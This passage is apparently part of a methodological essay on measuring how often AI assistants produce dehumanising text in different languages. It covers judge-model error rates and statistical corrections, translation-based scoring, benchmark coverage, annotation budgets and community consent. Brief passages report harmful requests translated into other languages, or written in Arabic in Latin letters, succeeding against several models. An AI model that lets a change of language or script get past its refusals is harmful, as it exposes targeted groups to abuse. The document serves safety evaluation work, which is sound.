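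Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a raw score overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The error changes direction at a true rate of (1 − c) / (2 − s − c), where s is the instrument's sensitivity and c is its specificity. This threshold is 3.2% for the English instrument and 0.2% for the second-language one, so a measured rate of about 0.6% is too high in English and far too low in the second language.

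A tester could easily overlook the low sensitivity, because the second-language instrument still labels 96.2% of all answers correctly. An instrument that never flagged anything would be correct on 96.0%. When failures are rare, overall agreement with human labels depends mostly on how the instrument labels harmless text.

Published checks often report only this kind of agreement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government AI safety bodies. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese labels, 15.0% of Telugu labels and no more than 5% of Swahili labels. The most common disagreements involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, many of which the judge accepted. Those errors lower the judge's sensitivity, but the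 disagreement rate alone doesn't show by how much.

Low sensitivity also weakens the 3/n bound. If the true rate is p and the instrument's sensitivity is s, the measured rate is at least p·s. When the instrument flags nothing in n answers, the upper bound on the true rate is therefore 3/(n·s). With 0 of 300 answers flagged, that bound is 1.2% for the English instrument and 10% for the other one.

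*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, reports a batch in which the automated judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's sensitivity was about 0.2.

### Recovering the true rate

A tester who knows s and c can work backwards from the measured rate. Multiplying out the formula and collecting the terms in p gives:

m = p(s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

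p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges. It recovers both true rates in the invented example:

English: (0.00669 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.00169 / 0.845 = 0.2%

Second language: (0.00592 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.10 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.00392 / 0.098 = 4.0%

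The correction is exact here because the example gives exact values. In practice, a tester has to estimate s and c from labelled texts, and the formula divides any error in the numerator by s + c − 1, which is zero when an instrument flags dehumanising and harmless texts equally often. In the second language, s + c − 1 is 0.098, so an error in the measured rate becomes about ten times larger.

Suppose the tester estimates specificity from 500 harmless answers in the second language. On average, the instrument will wrongly flag one of them, but it could easily flag none or two by chance. In the table, sensitivity stays at 0.10 and the measured rate at 0.592%.

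| False alarms in 500 harmless answers | Estimated specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 0.998 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.996 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.994 | −0.1% |

Three or more false alarms would occur about 8% of the time, and the corrected rate would then fall below zero, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem with three of its four corrected rates, where the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 1 − c, which was 3.2% for its judge. This convention is reasonable, but it can make a noisy result look like a floor score.

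When a tool scores answers poorly, reading a few hundred answers can give a more precise estimate than correcting thousands of scores. For the second language, with 10,000 scored answers and 500 labelled texts of each kind, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of error of about ±4.3 percentage points. If native speakers read 300 randomly chosen answers and labelled them correctly, the margin would be about ±2.2 points.

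### Error rates from another language

A tester with no labelled data in the second language might use the English values of s and c, which would give a corrected rate of (0.00592 − 0.005) / 0.845, or 0.11%. The tester would conclude that the assistant was about twice as safe in the second language as in English, when it was twenty times worse. Lee and colleagues explain that the correction works even when the true rate differs between two sets of answers, provided the instrument's error rates are the same in both.

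*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a similar reversal with real data. It compares two models answering biology questions, but the calculation is the same for two languages. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler corrected the judge's scores using one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, and the confidence interval excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better, which is too wide to be useful. The judge was especially bad at assessing Gemma, with an s + c − 1 of only 0.09.

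Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from the human-labelled answers and gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, which was still too much. The method needs labelled answers from each model compared, and presumably in each language.

Error rates can also change within one language. Suppose, using invented figures, that an instrument catches 90% of explicit dehumanisation and 30% of the implicit kind. On social-media posts where 80% of the dehumanisation is explicit, it catches 78% overall. If safety tuning has removed most of the explicit cases from an assistant's answers, so that only 10% of the remaining dehumanisation is explicit, the instrument catches 36%. A near-zero score in English may therefore hide more dehumanisation than a test on posts would suggest.

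### Why both gaps can occur in one language

The invented example combines weak refusals with a weak instrument, which is plausible because both depend on text in the language. Developers build assistants and language-model judges in much the same way, often from similar web data. If that data contains few uses of a local insult, such as "the wonderful ones" in Sudan, the assistant and the judge may both miss it.

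In Swahili, models seem to have trouble both refusing harmful requests and recognising toxic text. Two of the small models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused fewer than 40% of harmful requests in Swahili. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared models on many kinds of judgment across languages and found that accuracy on human-translated toxicity items was 37 points lower in Swahili. Accuracy at identifying a text's topic hardly changed across languages, so a model can recognise what a Swahili text is about and still misjudge whether it is toxic.

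The same study suggests that machine-translated test items can hide an instrument's weakness. Accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. The study attributes this difference to the toxicity items, which people translated into Swahili and a language model translated into Tamil. A tester who checks a judge on machine translations of English examples may therefore overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

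The two gaps don't always occur together. In the test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini often wrote hateful posts in Tamil, yet it judged Tamil sentences fairly accurately. Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, but the judge that Vij and colleagues used disagreed with people much more often in Japanese than in Swahili. It is unclear how often the two gaps occur together for dehumanisation.

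### When false alarms exaggerate the gap

An instrument can also make an assistant look worse in a language than it is. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 0.2% and the instrument's sensitivity is 0.85 in both English and another language. If specificity is 0.995 in English but 0.96 in the other language, the scores are 0.67% and 4.2%, a sixfold difference that comes entirely from false alarms.

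False alarms are common on harmless text that resembles hate speech. PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69.0% of Sabadin and colleagues' sentences of this kind in Arabic and 60.7% in English. The differences between languages were no larger than chance would produce for false alarms, but they were larger for missed hate. PolyGuard missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic and 0.7% in English.

Checking only false alarms can be badly misleading. The larger version of Qwen3Guard that Sabadin and colleagues tested had its lowest false-alarm rate, 19.9%, in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. It also missed 77.1% of the implicit hate there, more than in any other language. On these sentences, s + c − 1 is only 0.03, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would multiply an error in the measured rate by about 33. A keyword list flagged nothing because its Hindi entries were in a different script, so its measured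 rate would have been zero whatever the true rate.

In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) found that scores from Perspective API, the automatic toxicity scorer, differed between languages even for simple, easily translated toxic sentences. Instead of comparing raw scores across languages, they reported how much a safety method reduced toxicity relative to the original model in the same language. If a yes-or-no instrument has no false alarms and is equally sensitive before and after the change, its sensitivity cancels out of the relative reduction. But a 50% reduction could be a fall from 8% to 4% or from 0.4% to 0.2%, so it doesn't show how high the rate is.

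### Translating answers into English

A tester without an instrument for Amharic could machine-translate the answers and score the English versions. The score would then depend on the translation as well as the English instrument. Suppose the translation preserves the dehumanising meaning 70% of the time, and the English instrument catches 85% of those cases. The combined sensitivity is 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60. With a specificity of 0.99, the second language in the invented example would have a measured rate of 3.3%, close to its true rate of 4%.

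Translation helps much less if the dehumanisation is implicit. If the translator preserves the meaning 30% of the time and the English instrument catches 40% of those cases, the combined sensitivity is 12%. The score would be 1.4%, compared with 1.0% for an assistant that never dehumanised anyone.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o judged the same answers before and after machine translation into English. After translation, the share it labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1% for Igbo and from 51.4% to 58.8% for Swahili. The researchers chose the samples to include both labels, so these figures aren't estimates of how often models give harmful answers. The increases would make sense if GPT-4o had missed harm in the original answers.

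But other checks in the study make this less certain. In a second Swahili sample, the share of answers labelled harmful was 49.7% before translation and 49.1% after. In the first Igbo sample, using a different translator changed more than a quarter of the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled fewer of the original Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole answers harmful than GPT-4o had. Without labels from native speakers, nobody can say whether translation revealed missed harm or added false alarms.

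*Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-tuned language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. If a tester drops the untranslated answers or counts them as harmless, the score leaves out the worst ones. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested and improved detection in 11 of 17, but mostly in high-resource languages.

A translator that doesn't refuse offensive text can still lose its local meaning. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) used human-checked examples to help models preserve offensive language when translating from Singlish. This improved the results, but the study still lists implicit and context-dependent toxicity as unsolved. Translating text into English before scoring it is therefore most useful for comparisons with animals or vermin that mean much the same in both languages.

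### When an English floor score would carry over

If the prompts are independent and the test catches 85% of dehumanising answers, 0 flags in 300 English answers would put the English rate below about 1.2% for that kind of request. The same limit would apply in Amharic if the assistant understood the requests, refused them as often as in English, and gave answers that were no more dehumanising than its English ones.

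Some current models may come close to meeting the condition on refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often translated harmful requests succeeded against several open models. In nine languages, including Amharic, Basque and Bengali, the success rate was at most 0.6% for Qwen-27B and 2.4% for gpt-oss. For Olmo-32B, it ranged from 7.8% in Amharic to 25.8% in Albanian. One model's results therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and none of these figures is specific to dehumanisation.

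To confirm a low rate in Amharic, a tester would need to know the instrument's sensitivity and specificity on an assistant's Amharic answers. These don't have to match the English values, but a less sensitive instrument needs a larger test. If the instrument flags nothing, showing that the true rate is below 1% takes about 350 independent answers at a sensitivity of 0.85 and 3,000 at 0.10. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the score doesn't depend on the true rate, so no number of answers would be enough.

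## Testing an assistant that is used worldwide

Developers who want to test whether an assistant dehumanises people in its users' languages would have to build most of the test themselves. General safety research could supply some parts, but most of that research still concerns English.

### What existing tests cover

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. All the papers came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading body for research on language technology. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Swahili and Telugu appeared mostly in studies of many languages at once, and Afrikaans only in one paper that covered about 30. Half of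 the English-only papers never mentioned English, so readers could easily assume the results applied to other languages.

The review leaves out machine-learning conferences and unreviewed papers, and many multilingual tests have appeared since 2024. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) covers some of these among its 37 benchmarks, 27 on safety and 10 on general ability. Low-resource languages are the main focus of nine of the ten ability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Researchers can evidently collect material in these languages, but they have seldom done so for safety. Central Asia, the indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing.

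Eight of the 37 benchmarks consist entirely of material by native speakers, two entirely of translations from English and two entirely of synthetic text. The other 25 are mixtures. Mustafa and Wu call translation the dominant method, but the counts can't confirm this because they don't show how much of each mixture is translated. The categories are also imprecise. When both reviewers scored the same 12 benchmarks, they agreed only slightly better than chance on how native the material was (kappa 0.21), and they later made their definitions more precise.

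### Choosing languages by use and risk

Lucas and colleagues recommend testing 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of six resource classes and a mix of regions and scripts. This would ensure that testers include low-resource languages, but the criteria leave out how many people use the assistant in each language and what could happen if it failed there. Testers should also include the assistant's most used languages and those spoken where hostility between groups could turn violent, even if few people there use the assistant.

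The concern about violence comes from social media platforms, which distribute what people write, whereas an assistant writes the text itself. Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*, citing Reuters, reports that Facebook hired its first Burmese-language moderator in 2013 and went from two to four in 2015. The company later had 18 million users in Myanmar. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) explains that over 90% of phones in the country used Zawgyi, a Burmese text encoding incompatible with the international standard. A company official told Reuters that this made it hard for automated systems to identify racial slurs.

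BSR (2018), a non-profit organisation, consulted about 60 people in Myanmar for an assessment that Facebook commissioned and paid for, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Warofka (2018) writes in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that by November 2018 Facebook had 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages. The share of removed or restricted hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. That is an improvement, but this share doesn't measure sensitivity, because it leaves out hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught.

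Amnesty International (2023) found similar failures during the war in northern Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022. Facebook's moderation failed to detect content against Tigrayans or respond to it properly, while its algorithms helped spread it. In October 2021, Facebook posts shared the photograph and home address of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and accused him of corruption and of supporting the Tigrayan side. His son says he reported the posts immediately. Gunmen killed Amare on 3 November, and Facebook replied to the son eight days later. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputes Amnesty's findings.

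Poor language coverage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Amnesty puts much of the blame on the algorithms, and acting slowly on a user's report is a different failure from not detecting a post. The accusations against Amare, as his son describes them, did not compare him to an animal or a machine, so a test limited to dehumanising language would miss a request to write such a post.

People threatening a group may not speak that group's language. In Myanmar, the people most at risk were the Rohingya, but much of the abuse was in Burmese. Amare's family were Tigrayans living among Amharic speakers. A tester concerned about Tigrayans should therefore include Amharic as well as Tigrinya.

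### Native requests beside translations

Translated requests allow comparison between languages, but they reflect what an English writer thought people might ask. *IndoSafety*, the Indonesian test set, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. Mustafa and Wu did not find these categories in two widely used Western lists of harms. Native speakers can write requests that cover such subjects, but those requests may be harder or easier to refuse than the English ones.

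ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 53% of the prompts in *FLAMES*, a Chinese benchmark, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu link the difference to local values and social norms. But *FLAMES* also uses adversarial prompts, which are designed to trick the model, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to culture.

A tester can separate the effect of language from that of the request by running every request in two languages. Half of the requests would be written in English and half in Amharic, and a bilingual speaker would translate each half into the other language. If the assistant refused a request originally written in Amharic when it was asked in English but not in Amharic, language would be the likely cause. If it answered in both, the request itself got past the safety training. Faruna's West African test did not include this comparison.

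Machine translation can provide first drafts, but people need to revise them. For *LinguaSafe*, Ning and colleagues had a language model adapt the drafts and people refine them. This cut the share of faulty prompts by more than four-fifths, to 12% in Bengali and 3% in Malay.

The requests should also look like what users type. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 do not account for dialects or for mixing languages. Yong and colleagues describe a study in which models that were safe in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers when prompted in Arabic written in Latin letters, as many Arabic speakers write it online.

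### Sorting and grading the answers

Native speakers should sort each answer into one of four categories: refusal, dehumanising answer, harmless answer and comprehension failure. An apology for not speaking Amharic well is a comprehension failure, even though it can look like a refusal. These invented results for 200 requests for dehumanising text show why the fourth category matters.

| | English | Second language |
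|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 170 | 50 |
| Dehumanising answer | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless answer | 22 | 26 |
| Comprehension failure | 4 | 120 |

The assistant dehumanises people in 2% of its answers in both languages. Excluding comprehension failures, the rate is still 2% in English (4 of 196) but 5% in the second language (4 of 80). Today's users face the 2% rate, but it might rise towards 5% in the second language when a later model learns that language better. A tester should report both rates, along with refusals of harmless requests, which only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure systematically.

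A graded label might still distinguish between languages when a yes-or-no label gives scores at or near zero for all of them. Cheboi and colleagues had annotators in Kenya and Sudan mark each post 0 for "not", 1 for "potentially" or 2 for "definitely", and tick separate boxes for features such as dehumanisation. If an assistant's answers never earned a 2 in either of two languages, but 5% earned a 1 in the first and 20% in the second, a tester who counted only definite cases would report zero for both. With the graded scale, about 75 answers per language would detect the difference four times out of five. By comparison, telling a true rate of 0.2% from one of 1% would take about 1,500 answers per language.

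The drawback is that people agree less about mild cases. Assenmacher and colleagues' annotators barely agreed on whether a post portrayed a group as cold or interchangeable. The rule for settling disagreements therefore affects the result. Cheboi and colleagues gave tied posts the lower mark so that their figures would be a lower bound on hate speech. An upper bound is more useful for a safety test, and the tester could report the result both ways, once with ties given the lower mark and once with ties given the higher.

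A score of 1 may also mean something different to annotators in another country. One way around this is to compare groups within each language. The assistant would write the same kind of paragraph about the islanders and about their neighbours, and annotators who couldn't see the names would judge which group seemed more capable or warmer. If the islanders were judged less favourably in Amharic but not in English, the difference would be hard to attribute to stricter Amharic annotators.

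### Native speakers, sample sizes and cost

A test with thousands of answers needs an automated instrument, whose error rates can differ greatly between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in Singapore in which the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.9% in Singlish and 2.3% in Tamil. Native speakers therefore have to label a sample of answers in each language. The tester can use these labels to estimate the instrument's sensitivity and specificity and correct the measured rate.

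A random sample of answers is enough to estimate specificity but usually not sensitivity, because it contains too few dehumanising texts. In the Kenyan data, 70 of 5,653 training posts (1.2%) counted as polarising. If 1% of an assistant's answers were dehumanising, 1,000 random answers would include about ten, and a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Native speakers could write 100 dehumanising answers in the assistant's polite style, which would reduce the margin to about 8 points. The estimate would cover only the kinds of dehumanisation that the writers thought of, so they should also read some of the assistant's answers that the instrument did not flag.

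The table gives a rough budget for one language, and the times in it are guesses. Half of the 400 requests ask for dehumanising text, and the other half are harmless.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write new requests | 200, at 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Correct translated requests | 200, at 5 minutes each | 17 |
| Label the assistant's answers | 400, three people, 2 minutes each | 40 |
| Write texts to check the instrument | 200, at 10 minutes each | 33 |
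| Label those texts | 200, three people, 2 minutes each | 20 |
| Train annotators and discuss disagreements | five people, 10 hours each | 50 |
| Total | | 193 |

*RTP-LX*, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its material, according to Mustafa and Wu. At those rates, the work would cost $3,700 to $10,400 per language, or up to about $260,000 for 25 languages. Recruiting, managing and supporting annotators would add to this.

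With that budget, the test could detect only large differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate of 20% when the others have a rate of 10%. If that language's rate were 15%, the test would need about 800 cases. With 800 requests of each kind, the budget would rise to about 460 hours, or between $8,800 and $25,000. Reporting separate results for each form of dehumanisation would require that many cases per form.

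### Averages and the worst-served language

An average over languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues took harmlessness scores for four older models from an earlier study and also reported each model's lowest score.

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language of lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
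| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the highest average score, but PaLM-2 has the highest minimum score. The choice of languages affects the results even more than the choice between average and minimum. If the test covered only English, Chinese, French, Russian, German and Spanish, Vicuna would average 89 and ChatGPT 90, and the results wouldn't show Vicuna's failure in Bengali. Llama-2 has no scores for Bengali or Arabic, so its minimum isn't comparable with the others.

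A test report should give each language's failure rate, the number of answers behind it and a 95% confidence interval, and should name the worst-served language. Readers can't see any of this when a developer publishes only a pooled rate, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5. Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still works when there are no failures. For 0 failures in 200 answers, it runs from 0 to 1.9%, while the usual textbook formula gives an interval with zero width.

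### Why the gap between languages is inflated

The difference between the best and worst languages makes an obvious headline, but chance alone will produce one. If an assistant has the same true failure rate p in every language, and the tester scores n answers in each, the expected gap is roughly:

expected gap ≈ d × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the typical random error in one language's rate. The multiplier d grows with the number of languages, because a larger set is more likely to include a rate that is unusually high or low by chance. It is about 1.1 for two languages, 2.3 for five, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty. With ten languages, a failure rate of 10% and 100 answers per language, the random error is 3 percentage points and the expected gap is about 9. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this case and got a gap of 9.2 points. With 400 answers per language, the gap was still 4.6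 points.

The effect can look dramatic when failure rates are near zero. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in all ten languages and the tester scores 300 answers in each. On average, the worst-scoring language will show about six failures (2%), and the best-scoring will show one or none. A journalist could then report that the assistant is several times more dangerous in one language than in another, even though it is equally safe in both.

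Bootstrapping, a common way to put a confidence interval on such a figure, doesn't solve the problem. It repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the gap. In the simulations, its 95% intervals never included zero when the true gap was zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

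A permutation test works better. The tester pools all the results, reassigns them to languages at random and calculates the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect if language made no difference. Requests built from the same template have to stay together in the shuffle. Sabadin and colleagues used this test to separate chance from real differences in PolyGuard's errors. The gap in false alarms was 12.3 points, against 12.6 expected by chance, and the gap in missed implicit hate was 39.3 points, against 12.7 expected.

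Even a real difference in measured rates may come from errors in the measuring instrument, so the tester should correct for those errors in each language before comparing. The tester should also retest the language with the worst result, using new requests, because its first score is probably too pessimistic. A language is more likely to rank last when chance has worsened its score.

### Annotators and community consent

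Cost is a fair objection, especially for smaller testers. A large developer can afford the budget above, but $10,000 per language may be out of reach for a small university group, which may also need partners. *AfriHate*, the hate-speech collection in fifteen African languages, required more than 20 institutions as well as outside funding. If money is short, testing five well-chosen languages properly is probably more useful than running unchecked translations in 25.

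Annotation can also harm the people who do it. Some Sudanese annotators read posts about a war in their own country, sometimes just after atrocities, and several Kenyan and Sudanese participants found the work heavier than they had expected. Cheboi and colleagues recommend short sessions and wellbeing support. Many participants also found the work meaningful, but they were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part and had helped design the task, so people hired only to label text might cope less well.

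Most of an assistant's answers will be milder than wartime posts. But writing 100 dehumanising texts for the instrument check could be worse for annotators than reading them, particularly if they belong to the group described. Where labelled posts already exist, as in Amharic, annotators could adapt those instead. Nobody should have to write such texts about their own group.

Communities may have reasons not to help. Several of the peacebuilders worried that governments could use the same classifiers for surveillance. Lucas and colleagues argue that a community should be able to refuse, or to allow research on its language data while prohibiting commercial use. They cite Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities have kept control over their language data.

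It is harder to say who can consent to a test on behalf of tens of millions of speakers, especially when some of them are likely to write abuse and others to be targeted by it. A panel drawn only from the majority could approve the test and still overlook how the language is used to demean a minority. The targeted groups need to help design the test and do some of the annotation.

A refusal to supply test data also doesn't make the assistant safe in that language, and people may still use it. Yong and colleagues want developers to warn users about languages in which they have done no safety training. Developers should likewise state in their published results which languages they have not tested, whatever the reason.
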